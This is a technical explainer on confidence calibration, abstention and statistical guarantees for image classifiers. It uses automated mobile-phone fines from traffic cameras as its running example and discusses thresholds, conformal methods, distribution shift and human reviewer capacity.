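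The most common fix is *temperature scaling*. The developer leaves the network unchanged and collects labelled images it was not trained on, then divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, choosing the T whose probabilities best fit the labels. A T above 1 moves the scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

Suppose a camera's classifier gives a group of images a logit difference of 4, or a score of 0.982, but only 88% of them show an offence. Scaling with T = 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the score to 0.881, which is close to the actual rate. In the running example, the cost rule set the threshold for an automatic fine at 0.995, which the uncalibrated model reaches at a logit difference of about 5.3. After scaling, an image with that difference scores only 0.934, so about one in fifteen drivers at the uncalibrated model's threshold would be innocent,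 instead of the one in 200 that the operator intended.

The calibration images have to contain offences in the same proportion as real traffic. If half of them show an offence but only one driver in a thousand commits one, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of under 1%.

A low ECE across all images is also weak evidence that a camera system's high scores are accurate, because almost every driver is innocent and gets a score near zero. If the scores above 0.98 are too high by 0.2 but make up only one image in 2,000, they add just 0.0001 to the ECE. A buyer should ask for the calibration error among the high scores alone.

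*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested temperature scaling on older and newer networks with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The older networks tended to be overconfident, as earlier research had found. The newer ones were underconfident on familiar images, so a developer can't assume which way the scores are off. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, a newer network, from 0.094 to 0.016. It helped the older Vision Transformer less, cutting its ECE from 0.038 to 0.021.

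### Why calibration does not find the mistakes

As the hand-at-the-ear example showed, a calibrated model can give innocent and guilty drivers the same score. Suppose a calibrated model scores a thousand images at 0.9 and is right on 900 of them. If reviewers take 200 at random, about 80 mistakes remain among the other 800. A second calibrated model is also right on 900, but it scores 800 images at 0.99 and 200 at 0.54. Referring the 200 low-scoring images leaves about eight mistakes. The second model is more useful because it is better at ranking correct answers above mistakes.

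Temperature scaling can't turn the first model into the second. With two classes, dividing every logit by the same temperature T keeps the images in the same order of certainty, so an operator who refers the 200 least certain images refers the same 200 before and after. With three or more classes the order can change, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that this requires finely matched logits. In its example, one image has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher maximum probability at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at T = 3 (0.428 against 0.411).

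They compared several methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in a hundred classes, and averaged the results over five training runs. Their measure of ranking starts from a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. The shortfall is the average amount by which the model's accuracy falls below that ideal across all levels of coverage, so 0.033 means 3.3 percentage points. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives these figures for a small network and for ResNet-18, a widely used medium-sized one:

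| Method | ECE, small network | Ranking shortfall, small network | ECE, ResNet-18 | Ranking shortfall, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximum probability | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error and barely changed the ranking. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), an earlier study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, also found that when temperature scaling improves a network's ranking, it doesn't necessarily improve its calibration, or vice versa. An operator who wants to use the cost rule needs good calibration so that the threshold matches the actual chance of error, and good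 ranking so that fewer mistakes get past the threshold.

### Scores added to a finished network

The maximum probability is the easiest score to compute because the network already produces it. *Entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, takes only slightly more computation. In a two-class camera system, entropy ranks the images in the same order as the maximum probability because it depends only on that probability.

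An ensemble usually does better. The developer trains the same kind of network several times from different random starting points and averages the outputs. If one network gives a photograph 0.97 and four others give it 0.40, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.93, the average is 0.69 and the image goes to a reviewer. In the table above, an ensemble of five cut the ranking shortfall by about a fifth on ResNet-18 and by about a quarter on the small network. Five networks need five times the computing, which may be a problem inside a roadside camera. Because they learn from the same pictures, all five may also make the same mistake about a driver scratching his head.

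Another option is a second network that predicts when the first will fail. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues published in 2019, learns to estimate the probability that the first network gave to the *correct* class. Suppose the first network's highest probability is 0.95, for an offence, but the driver is innocent. The correct class got only 0.05, so ConfidNet learns to output a low number for similar pictures. ConfidNet needs many examples of the first network's mistakes, but a network that has fitted its training images closely makes few mistakes on them.

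Rabanser and Papernot trained a similar second network on held-out images to test whether it could predict the main network's errors better than the main network's own score. On CIFAR-10, an easier collection with ten classes, it did almost no better. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 car models, it detected errors that the plain probability had missed. A camera supplier could run the same test. If the second network predicts errors better than the supplier's score, that score leaves out useful information.

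*Distance-based* scores are computed from the features before the final layer discards most of them. The developer records the average features of each class in the training data and measures how far a new image is from the nearest average. The *Mahalanobis distance* also accounts for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this score alongside one based on the *energy* of the logits. The energy score uses the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. In the earlier example, logits of 21 and 16 gave the same probability as logits of 1 and −4, but the logarithms are about 21 and 1, so the energy score differs between the two images.

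When images are familiar, a distance score is a poor replacement for the plain probability. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared how well different scores picked out its 708 mistakes among 10,000 test images. Given one random mistake and one random correct answer, the maximum probability ranked the mistake as more doubtful 92.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a simple distance to the average of the predicted class. Combining the distance with the probability and entropy gave 88.1%, which was still worse than the probability alone. The experiment used a single training run and no unfamiliar images, and its distance score ignored correlations between features. It is fair evidence about ambiguous images but not about unfamiliar ones, which researchers mainly developed distance scores to detect.

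### One threshold or two?

An operator can also keep using the classifier's probability to catch ambiguous images and add a separate check for unfamiliar ones. The system then decides a case alone only if the image passes both thresholds. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this arrangement on a mix of ordinary test images and images from outside the known classes. They counted a mistake whenever the system accepted an image from outside those classes. Some of these images resembled the known classes, as an ice pack resembles a phone, and others were clearly different, such as handwritten digits or textures.

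This table shows the average error rate over all levels of coverage, with plain probability alone and with the best of the second scores tested. The ImageNet network was DeiT-B, a transformer.

| Test | Plain probability | With the best second score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar outsiders | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, clearly different outsiders | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, similar outsiders | 24.1% | 22.6% |
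| ImageNet, clearly different outsiders | 9.8% | 7.7% |

The second score helped noticeably with clearly different images and slightly with similar ones. Distance again did badly when used alone. On CIFAR-100 with similar outsiders, the Mahalanobis score had an average error rate of 34.0%, compared with 20.3% for plain probability. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score gave the best result in both rows when used as a second check.

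These figures overstate how well the two-threshold system works, because the measure uses the test images themselves to pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage, so adding a second threshold can never make the result worse. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 pictures as the outsiders and then tested them on handwritten digits. On a 0-to-100 measure of how well a system accepts correct answers and rejects everything else, the plain probability alone reached 24.4 and the two scores together reached 26.0. With thresholds chosen on the digits, the pair would have reached 31.9. The second score therefore added 1.6 points, but choosing the thresholds on different outsiders lost 5.9.

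Better training can matter more than a more sophisticated score. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a method they call SURE+, which distorts and blends the training images and averages the network's weights over time. With plain probability as the only score, SURE+ cut the average error rate from 20.2% to 17.3% with similar outsiders and from 36.8% to 31.4% with clearly different ones. Adding a second score to the ordinary network never did as well with similar outsiders, and the best such score only roughly matched SURE+ with clearly different ones. A supplier with a mediocre classifier should probably improve its training before adding more scores.

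Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, derive a single score from the network's intermediate layers and use it to detect misclassified images, unfamiliar images and images altered to fool the model. It outperformed existing methods in their experiments on two networks. A single score is easier to run, but it can't distinguish an image that needs a careful look from one that doesn't belong in the system.

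### Building abstention into training

The methods so far start from a network trained to answer every time. A developer can instead train the network to learn when to abstain. The simplest way is to add a third class, "reject", to "offence" and "no offence". No training image is labelled "reject", so the training loss, the number that training tries to make small, has to be defined so that choosing "reject" sometimes lowers it.

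One such method is Deep Gamblers, published by Liu and colleagues in 2019. It treats the network's probabilities as bets and adds a "reject" option for the part that is not bet on any class. The loss is −log(p + q/o), where p is the probability given to the correct class, q is the probability given to "reject" and o is a payoff that the developer chooses. If o is 1.25, putting all the probability on "reject" gives the same loss as giving the correct class a probability of 0.8. The network can therefore reduce its loss by using "reject" on images where it would otherwise tend to give the correct class a lower probability than that.

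LIMPID objects that a reject class concentrates on the boundary between the real classes. A reject class therefore helps with a shape that could be a phone or a wallet, but a pedestrian's T-shirt may be nowhere near that boundary. Self-adaptive training, which also adds an abstain class and softens doubtful labels as training goes on, improved on plain probability in the CIFAR-100 comparison, but the ensemble ranked better.

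The joint training that LIMPID preferred uses a separate rejection function instead, following a 2016 paper by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri. One function chooses the class and another, r, decides whether to answer. It answers when r is above zero. The loss for one image is

[r > 0 and the answer is wrong] + c × [r ≤ 0],

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The first term charges for mistakes, but only on images the system chose to answer. The second charges a fixed price c for each abstention, without which the system could avoid all mistakes by never answering. With two classes, c has to be below 0.5, because otherwise a random guess would cost no more than abstaining.

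For traffic fines, the developer would replace the single price for a mistake with the two that the cost rule uses.

The brackets jump between 0 and 1, so they give the training process no slope. Cortes and colleagues replaced them with smoother functions, including the *max-hinge* loss. *AbstainGNN* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to analyse abstention on graphs, such as the structures of molecules. With its balancing factors set to 1 and c to 0.1, the loss is the largest of 0.1 × (1 − r), 1 + (r − m)/2 and zero. The margin m is positive when the network scores the correct class highest and negative when the network is wrong.

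Suppose the network is confidently wrong about an image, with m = −2. The loss is 2.5 if the system answers with r = 1, but 0.5 if it firmly abstains with r = −3. If the network is right, with m = 3, the loss is 0 at r = 1 and 0.4 at r = −3. Training therefore lowers r on images like the first and raises it on images like the second.

A network with perfect probabilities would gain nothing from learning the two functions together. Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) point out in *RISAN* that Chow's rule already minimises the loss and needs only thresholds on the true probability. Joint learning can help when the probabilities are wrong, as they usually are. Kalra and colleagues built a network that learns both functions and takes the loss for abstaining as an input. On mammograms and pictures of cats and dogs and of cars and trucks, among other data, they describe its results as comparable to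 those of the best existing methods, so joint training did not clearly improve on them.

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, sets a target for coverage instead of a price. The network has three outputs: a prediction, a gate that decides whether to accept it, and an auxiliary prediction. Its loss combines three parts:

- the average loss on the images that the gate accepts, which rewards the network for answering only where it does well;
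- a penalty of λ × (target − coverage)² whenever coverage falls below the target, which keeps the gate from rejecting too much;
- the auxiliary prediction's loss on all images, which makes the network keep learning features from the ones it rejects.

Kalra and colleagues criticise the fixed target because it doesn't let the data determine how many images to reject. Rare offences make the problem worse. If one driver in a thousand is holding a phone and the target is 99%, the gate can abstain on every picture with anything like a phone in it and still meet the target. It would make almost no mistakes, but it would send every offender's image to a reviewer. The system would then only clear drivers automatically, even if the operator wanted it to issue fines too. Setting separate weights for the two kinds of mistake and for a review avoids this.

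*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 18 methods from both families. In one set of results, where each model answered 90% of cases, the error rate was 26.1% with plain probability, 26.5% with SelectiveNet, 27.5% with ConfidNet and 25.8% with an ensemble. Each figure has an uncertainty of about one percentage point, so these differences are weak evidence that any method is better. Ignoring SelectiveNet's gate and ranking its answers by plain probability gave 26.1%, which suggests the trained gate added nothing there.

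### Rain, new cameras and new sites

These comparisons use standard research images, not photographs of drivers. The best available evidence on bad weather comes from clean test images to which researchers add snow, frost, fog, blur or electronic noise. Rabanser and Papernot found that a model's ranking gets worse as these effects get stronger. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports that on CIFAR-10 the shortfall grew from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the heaviest level, which is larger than any difference between methods in the earlier table. The shortfall also grew when they moved a cancer-detection model to images from a different hospital, the closest these studies come to testing a new camera site.

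*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same weakness in large networks for satellite images, which it tested under cloud, motion blur and other disturbances. Low confidence was a useful sign of a mistake on clean images, but the networks were confidently wrong on disturbed ones, so referring the low-confidence cases did not catch the errors. The networks' confidence could not be used to detect the change in conditions either.

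Calibrating beforehand doesn't reliably solve the problem. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling still helped the newer networks under mild disturbances but could make their calibration worse under severe ones. For EVA, one of those networks, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second most severe level and by 0.034 at the most severe. A likely reason is that these networks start out underconfident, so the developer's T raises their scores, which are then too high when bad conditions reduce accuracy. A camera calibrated on sunny days could have this problem in its first winter.

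Shin and Kim report the most encouraging result. Their method examines the features that the final layer ignores and checks whether they are typical of the predicted class. They set it up using only familiar images. Under changed conditions, it matched or improved on plain probability in 382 of 385 comparisons across five networks, and in the worst case it did almost as well. The count includes ties, so it doesn't show how large the typical gain was. The gains were larger where the plain probability ranked badly. This may explain why Gogulapati's distance score added so little, since it was tested on familiar images with a probability that already worked well.

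An operator can also check batches of images for changes. Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare the features of recent images with those of the training data. A single dim photograph is unremarkable, but a thousand from the same camera that are all dimmer than usual suggest a dirty lens or a failing flash. The test can't identify which drivers the model has misjudged, but it can give the operator a reason to suspend the model at that site.

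Even if the scores rank images well in the rain, the old threshold may not work. If every score rises by a similar amount, the order stays the same but more innocent drivers score above 0.995. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, therefore includes a stricter test, which sets one threshold for each method on one collection and applies it unchanged to five others. A camera supplier could do the same by fixing the threshold on clear-weather images from existing sites, then counting the wrongful fines the model would produce in rain, at night and on a road that wasn't in its training data.

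## Setting the threshold and proving what it guarantees

Testing a system for wrongful fines is difficult because nearly everyone who passes a camera is innocent, so even a tiny error rate matters. In 2025, New South Wales cameras detected a driver illegally using a phone in one of every 1,200 vehicles they checked, according to the head of the state's transport agency, quoted in Shepparton News. The true rate is probably a little higher, since cameras miss some offenders, but the detected rate is a good enough estimate.

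At that rate, about 833 in a million drivers are holding a phone. A detector that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent drivers produces 792 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 44% of its flags are correct. If the operator wants at most one fine in 1,000 to be wrongful, it can issue only 0.79 wrongful fines alongside the 792 correct ones, so the detector must wrongly flag fewer than one innocent driver in a million.

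When enforcement began, the cameras caught as many as one driver in 400. At that rate, 70% of the same detector's flags would have been correct. Its precision falls to 44% only because fewer drivers are holding phones.

### Reading a threshold off a curve

Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 images "offence" and careful staff have checked them all. The operator wants to issue fines automatically in the highest-scoring cases and refer the rest. The table uses invented figures, and coverage means the share of these 1,000 cases in which the system issues a fine automatically.

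| Fine automatically at or above | Automatic fines | Coverage | Wrongful fines | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 20% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.97 | 400 | 40% | 3 | 0.75% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 60% | 12 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 800 | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12% |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses it to describe how an abstaining classifier performs at every threshold. If at most 1% of automatic fines may be wrong, the operator chooses the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping selective risk within that limit. In the table, that threshold is 0.97, where coverage is 40% and the other 600 cases go to reviewers.

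Lowering the threshold from 0.97 to 0.90 adds 200 fines, of which nine are wrong. That is an error rate of 4.5%, more than twice the 2% average for all 600 fines. The cost rule applies to each image separately and would refer most of those 200 cases to a human.

### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare many scoring methods usually want a single number. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A classifier gets a better AURC by making fewer mistakes and by giving low scores to the ones it makes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as the selective risk expected when coverage is picked at random, whereas a camera operator would choose it deliberately.

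Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. Suppose a system ranks 20 cases by score and only the top one is wrong. The selective risk is 100% after one case, 50% after two and 33% after three, because the mistake counts in every later average. It adds 0.180 to the AURC, while a mistake in tenth place would add 0.038. One unlucky image can therefore make a classifier rank below a weaker one on AURC.

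Their alternative, AUGRC, averages the *generalised risk*, which counts the mistakes the system acts on as a share of all cases, including those it refers. At the 0.97 threshold in the table, this is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 400. A mistake in first place out of 20 now adds 0.050 and one in tenth place adds 0.028. If a is the classifier's accuracy and A is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random mistake, then

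AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)².

Raising either a or A always improves AUGRC by lowering it. With an accuracy a of 0.88 and an A of 0.9, AUGRC is about 0.018, so the system acts on a wrong answer in about 1.8% of cases, averaged over all thresholds.

The choice of measure changes which methods look best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six image collections, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking got the better AURC score because of a few confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

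This criticism is fair for research but matters less for automatic fines. If a system fines only the highest-scoring drivers, its most confident mistakes become wrongful fines, while a reviewer sees the less confident ones. Neither area measures the system's performance at the threshold in use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method with the better area can still do worse at a particular level of coverage. *SIEVES* suggests that coverage at the acceptable risk may be more useful when that risk is known, but warns that on a small dataset this figure can depend on a few answers.

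Comparing confidence scores also takes a lot of labelling. In ten tests with image classifiers, Kuboyama (2026) found in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that someone must label between 68% and 91% of 10,000 test images to be certain which of several scores has the best AUGRC. Images on which all the classifiers agree can stay unlabelled when comparing accuracy alone, but they may matter for AUGRC because two scores can rank the same mistake differently.

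### How many correct fines prove the limit?

The table can't show that a system meets a limit of one wrongful fine in 1,000. Even if the top 200 fines had all been correct, the evidence would be weak, because a system that gets one fine in 1,000 wrong has an 82% chance of getting all 200 right.

If a share b of all automatic fines is wrong, the chance of finding no mistake in n randomly chosen fines is (1 − b)^n. For 95% confidence that b is at most 0.001, a system exactly at that limit must have no more than a 5% chance of passing by luck:

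0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The operator therefore has to check 2,995 fines and find every one correct. A test that allows one mistake needs 4,742 fines.

The cases checked must be ones the system fined automatically, or would have, not random photographs. In the New South Wales example, 2,995 random photographs would include only two or three offenders, and it would take about 3.8 million drivers to produce 2,995 fines. Queensland issued that many fines about every ten days in 2024, so one test for the whole state is feasible. Testing each of its 21 portable devices and fixed lanes separately would take almost 63,000 checks, more than half the fines it issued that year.

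A system needs to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If one fine in 2,000 is wrong, the error rate is half the limit, but the system still fails the zero-mistake test 78% of the time. If one in 10,000 is wrong, it fails about 26% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the operator chose the threshold before seeing the sample. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps one with no mistakes may simply have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method allows for this. It sorts the labelled images by confidence and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. At each step it finds the bound b for which

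Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ,

where n is the number of accepted images, k the number of mistakes among them and δ the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With no mistakes, this reduces to the formula above.

The search tries about log₂ m thresholds on m labelled images, so the method divides δ by that number. With 8,000 images it takes 13 steps, and the required run of correct fines rises from 2,995 to 5,558. The operator can instead choose the threshold on one set of images and test it once on another.

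When Geifman and El-Yaniv asked for at most 1% error on CIFAR-10 with 99.9% confidence, their system classified 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the system can then decide fewer images. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers a search over pairs of thresholds and includes a known cost for each abstention.

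### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal* methods use labelled calibration cases to set a threshold with a guarantee about future cases, whatever model produced the scores. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives each case a loss, which here is 1 for a wrongful automatic fine and 0 for anything else. With n calibration images and a limit α, it picks the lowest threshold at which

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

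The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next image. With a million calibration images and a limit of one in 100,000, the operator chooses the lowest threshold that produces no more than nine wrongful fines. Staff only have to check the images that would lead to a fine at one of the thresholds being considered, because every other image has a loss of 0.

The chance that the next image leads to a wrongful fine is then at most α. But as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this probability is averaged over possible calibration sets as well as new images, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold with a wrongful-fine rate above α. A regulator approving a particular camera would probably prefer a bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, which holds for the threshold actually chosen with a stated level of confidence.

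Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The number of wrongful fines per image meets this condition, but wrongful fines as a share of all fines don't. If raising the threshold removes 100 correct fines and no wrongful ones, that share goes up.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original guarantee can then "fail arbitrarily badly" and adds a correction based on how much the result changes when one calibration case is added or removed. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and an error limit of 0.1, the estimated correction was only 0.006. With a limit of 0.001, a correction that size would be six times the limit, so a camera operator would need far more calibration images.

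Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, instead directly limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of mistakes among the cases a system selects. They show why this matters with a collection of molecules of which only 3% were active against an HIV target. Their conformal predictions included the right answer for 99% of the molecules, but over 35% of the molecules labelled simply "active" were inactive. Nearly all the others were labelled "active or inactive", which can't be wrong. A camera supplier could similarly be truthful in advertising 99% reliability while a third of its fines were wrong.

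The method gives each new image a p-value, roughly the share of calibration images that show an innocent driver and score at least as high. It then sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and selects the first k images, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most q × k / m. Here q is the permitted false discovery rate and m is the number of new images.

Fining 800 drivers out of a million with a q of 0.001 requires the 800th smallest p-value to be at most 0.0000008. That takes about 1.25 million calibration images, because the smallest p-value that n images can produce is 1/(n + 1). *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) notes that this kind of method can leave out many cases that qualify. In a system with reviewers, they would have more work, but the system would not necessarily miss more offences.

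The false discovery rate is also an average over batches, so a system can meet the limit over the long run despite a very bad day. If 10% of one day's fines are wrong and the next 99 equally busy days have no mistakes, the average is 0.1%.

### Which errors should the law limit?

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish the expected harm per case processed from the average harm per case acted on. They recommend the first measure for a fixed budget of harm, but note that it allows a few quite risky decisions. The second is better if only low-risk cases should be acted on, as with fines.

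Total errors per image would be the worst basis for a legal limit, because the total barely changes when wrongful fines double. Suppose a detector finds 95% of offenders and wrongly flags one innocent driver in a million. Among a million New South Wales drivers, about 840 of them offenders, it would miss 42 offenders and cause one wrongful fine. Doubling the wrongful fines would raise the total only from 43 errors to 44. Counting wrongful fines alone is better, but a limit of one per 100,000 images is looser than it sounds. Among the same million drivers, it would allow ten wrongful fines out of about 800 fines, or one in 80.

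A driver and a court want to know how often a notice like this one goes to an innocent person, and errors per fine come closer to measuring that. But this measure also depends on how many other people break the law. Throughout the next table, the detector wrongly flags one innocent driver in a million.

| Drivers holding a phone | Correct fines per million drivers | Wrongful fines per million drivers | Share of fines that are wrong |
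|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 2,375 | 1 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,200 | 792 | 1 | about 1 in 790 |
| 1 in 12,000 | 79 | 1 | about 1 in 80 |

An innocent driver faces the same risk in every row. New South Wales aimed to check each registered vehicle at least 20 times a year on average, an official told the Parkes Champion-Post. WhichCar puts the number of vehicles at 7.5 million, which makes 150 million checks a year. With one wrongful flag per million checks, about 150 innocent drivers would be fined each year, and each vehicle's yearly risk would be about one in 50,000.

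The law should limit false accusations per fine issued, because the presumption of innocence protects the people whom the state accuses. An authority that lets software make accusations should know how often they are false. It should use the same threshold at every site, strict enough to meet the limit even where the fewest drivers offend.

The limit should also apply to each type of offence separately. Suppose a system issues 9,000 fines for phones held to the ear, all correct, and 1,000 for phones on the lap, nine of them wrong. Overall, 0.09% of the fines are wrong, which meets a limit of 0.1%, but the error rate for phones on the lap is 0.9%, nine times the limit.

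An innocent driver's yearly risk of being fined should also be public, because a government that doubles its cameras may double the number of innocent people it fines without changing the share of fines that are wrong. Bai and Jin's method also allows losses between 0 and 1, so an operator could give more weight to a wrongful fine that leads to someone losing their licence than to one that only costs them money.

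### When the guarantee stops holding

The conformal guarantees require the calibration cases and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound and the 2,995-fine test need a slightly stronger assumption, that the cases are independent draws from the same source. Changes in traffic images can break both assumptions. For example, low winter sun produces glare that a summer sample didn't contain, and a camera on a new bridge photographs traffic from a different angle.

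A guarantee on the share of wrongful fines can also fail because the cameras deter offences. Suppose a system just met the limit of one wrongful fine in 1,000 when one driver in 400 was holding a phone. If deterrence cuts that rate to one in 1,200 and the detector's error rates stay the same, about one fine in 330 is wrong, three times the original share.

Bai and Jin extend their method to covariate shift, where only the mix of images changes. The extension may cover the new bridge if enough of its images resemble the calibration images. It doesn't cover a new phone design that looks like a wallet when folded, because the same dark shape is now more likely to be a phone. It also doesn't cover a popular wallet that starts to look like a phone, in which case more innocent drivers are fined.

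Images from the same place and time also provide little evidence about the rest of the network. Three thousand fines from one camera on one sunny day, for example, share the same light, angle and road. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) adapts conformal selection to grouped data. A simpler precaution is to spread the 2,995 checks over all the cameras and seasons the guarantee is supposed to cover.

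The checkers' labels must also be right. If the people checking the sample overlook three in ten wrongful fines, finding no mistakes in 2,995 fines shows only that at most one in 700 is wrong. The Dutch reviewer who reportedly missed Tim Hanssen's empty hand would have counted his fine as correct. Checkers can also be too strict. If they reject one correct fine in 1,000, even a perfect system fails the zero-mistake test 95% of the time.

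Repeating the test makes a lucky pass more likely. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, but with a fresh test every week for a year, it has a 93% chance of passing at least once. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a bound on selective risk that remains valid however often it is checked.

A guarantee should therefore specify the software version, sites and seasons it covers. If any of these changes, the operator should refer every proposed fine to a human until the system has passed a new test. A more cautious statistical method may not avoid this interruption. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) observes that predictions can become too vague to inform a decision when conditions change. A traffic camera system would then give "offence or no offence" as its answer for nearly every driver,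 leaving both possibilities open.

### When there are too few reviewers

Lenders and colleagues explain that an abstaining system can either minimize errors at a fixed coverage or maximize coverage at a fixed error rate. A camera operator may have limits on both, because the law restricts wrongful fines and the staff can review only so many images a day. The operator will then have to discard some cases.

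Suppose a camera network photographs a million drivers a day, its probabilities are calibrated and it fines automatically above 0.995. These invented figures show the cases above 0.05:

| Probability of an offence | Cases a day | Real offences among them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.995 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.50 to 0.995 | 300 | 240 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 300 | 105 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 600 | 96 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 900 | 63 |

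With enough staff for 1,200 reviews a day, the operator can refer every case scoring between 0.10 and 0.995 and discard those below 0.10. If half the reviewers leave, the operator must cut 600 cases a day from the queue. Raising the discard threshold to 0.25 would do this, but about 96 more offenders a day would escape a fine. Automatically fining everyone above 0.25 would also remove 600 cases, but about 255 innocent drivers would be fined every day.

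A staff shortage should therefore raise the discard threshold and leave the threshold for automatic fines alone. The cost rule alone doesn't ensure this, because the higher review cost that raises the discard threshold to 0.25 also lowers the threshold for automatic fines from 0.995 to 0.975. A fixed limit on wrongful fines keeps a reviewer shortage from weakening the standard of proof.

Finding the new discard threshold requires no labels. Shekhar and colleagues use unlabelled images to estimate how many cases a classifier will refer, and Lenders and colleagues describe setting the threshold at a percentile of recent scores. In this example, the system handles 300 automatic fines and 600 reviews a day, a total of 900 cases, so the discard threshold is the score that 900 of the last million images exceeded.

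The queue still varies from day to day. A fixed threshold with some spare capacity is easier to explain and defend than reviewing only the 600 highest-scoring referrals each day, because with a daily limit the same photograph might lead to a fine on a quiet day and be discarded on a busy one. The team can use the spare hours to check automatic fines. At 600 reviews a day, a single test of 2,995 fines would occupy the whole team for five days.

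## What the human reviewer needs

The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.995 rest on the assumption that the reviewer is always right. Real reviewers sometimes fine an innocent driver or let an offender go, and those mistakes do as much harm as the software's. An operator who accounts for reviewers' mistakes when setting the thresholds will send far fewer doubtful cases to a human.

### The cost rule with a fallible reviewer

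Suppose the reviewer wrongly fines 2% of the innocent drivers in the queue and misses 10% of the offenders. A wrongful fine still costs 400, a missed offence 40 and a review 2. If p is the probability that an image shows an offence, referring it now costs

2 + (1 − p) × 0.02 × 400 + p × 0.10 × 40 = 10 − 4p.

Referral has a lower expected cost than discarding the image only if 10 − 4p < 40p, which means p is above 10/44, or about 0.23. It has a lower expected cost than an automatic fine only if 10 − 4p < 400(1 − p), which means p is below 390/396, or about 0.985. The range of p in which referral is worthwhile therefore shrinks from 0.05–0.995 to 0.23–0.985.

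The lower threshold rises because sending weak cases to a reviewer who makes mistakes creates wrongful fines. In a batch of 1,000 images, each with a 0.1 chance of showing an offence, the reviewer catches 90 of the 100 offenders but also fines 18 of the 900 innocent drivers. One in six of these fines is wrong, even though the reviewer correctly clears 98% of innocent drivers. Reviewing the batch costs 9,600 in total, compared with 4,000 for discarding it.

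| Innocent drivers wrongly fined by the reviewer | Offenders missed | Discard below | Fine automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.985 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.984 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.981 |

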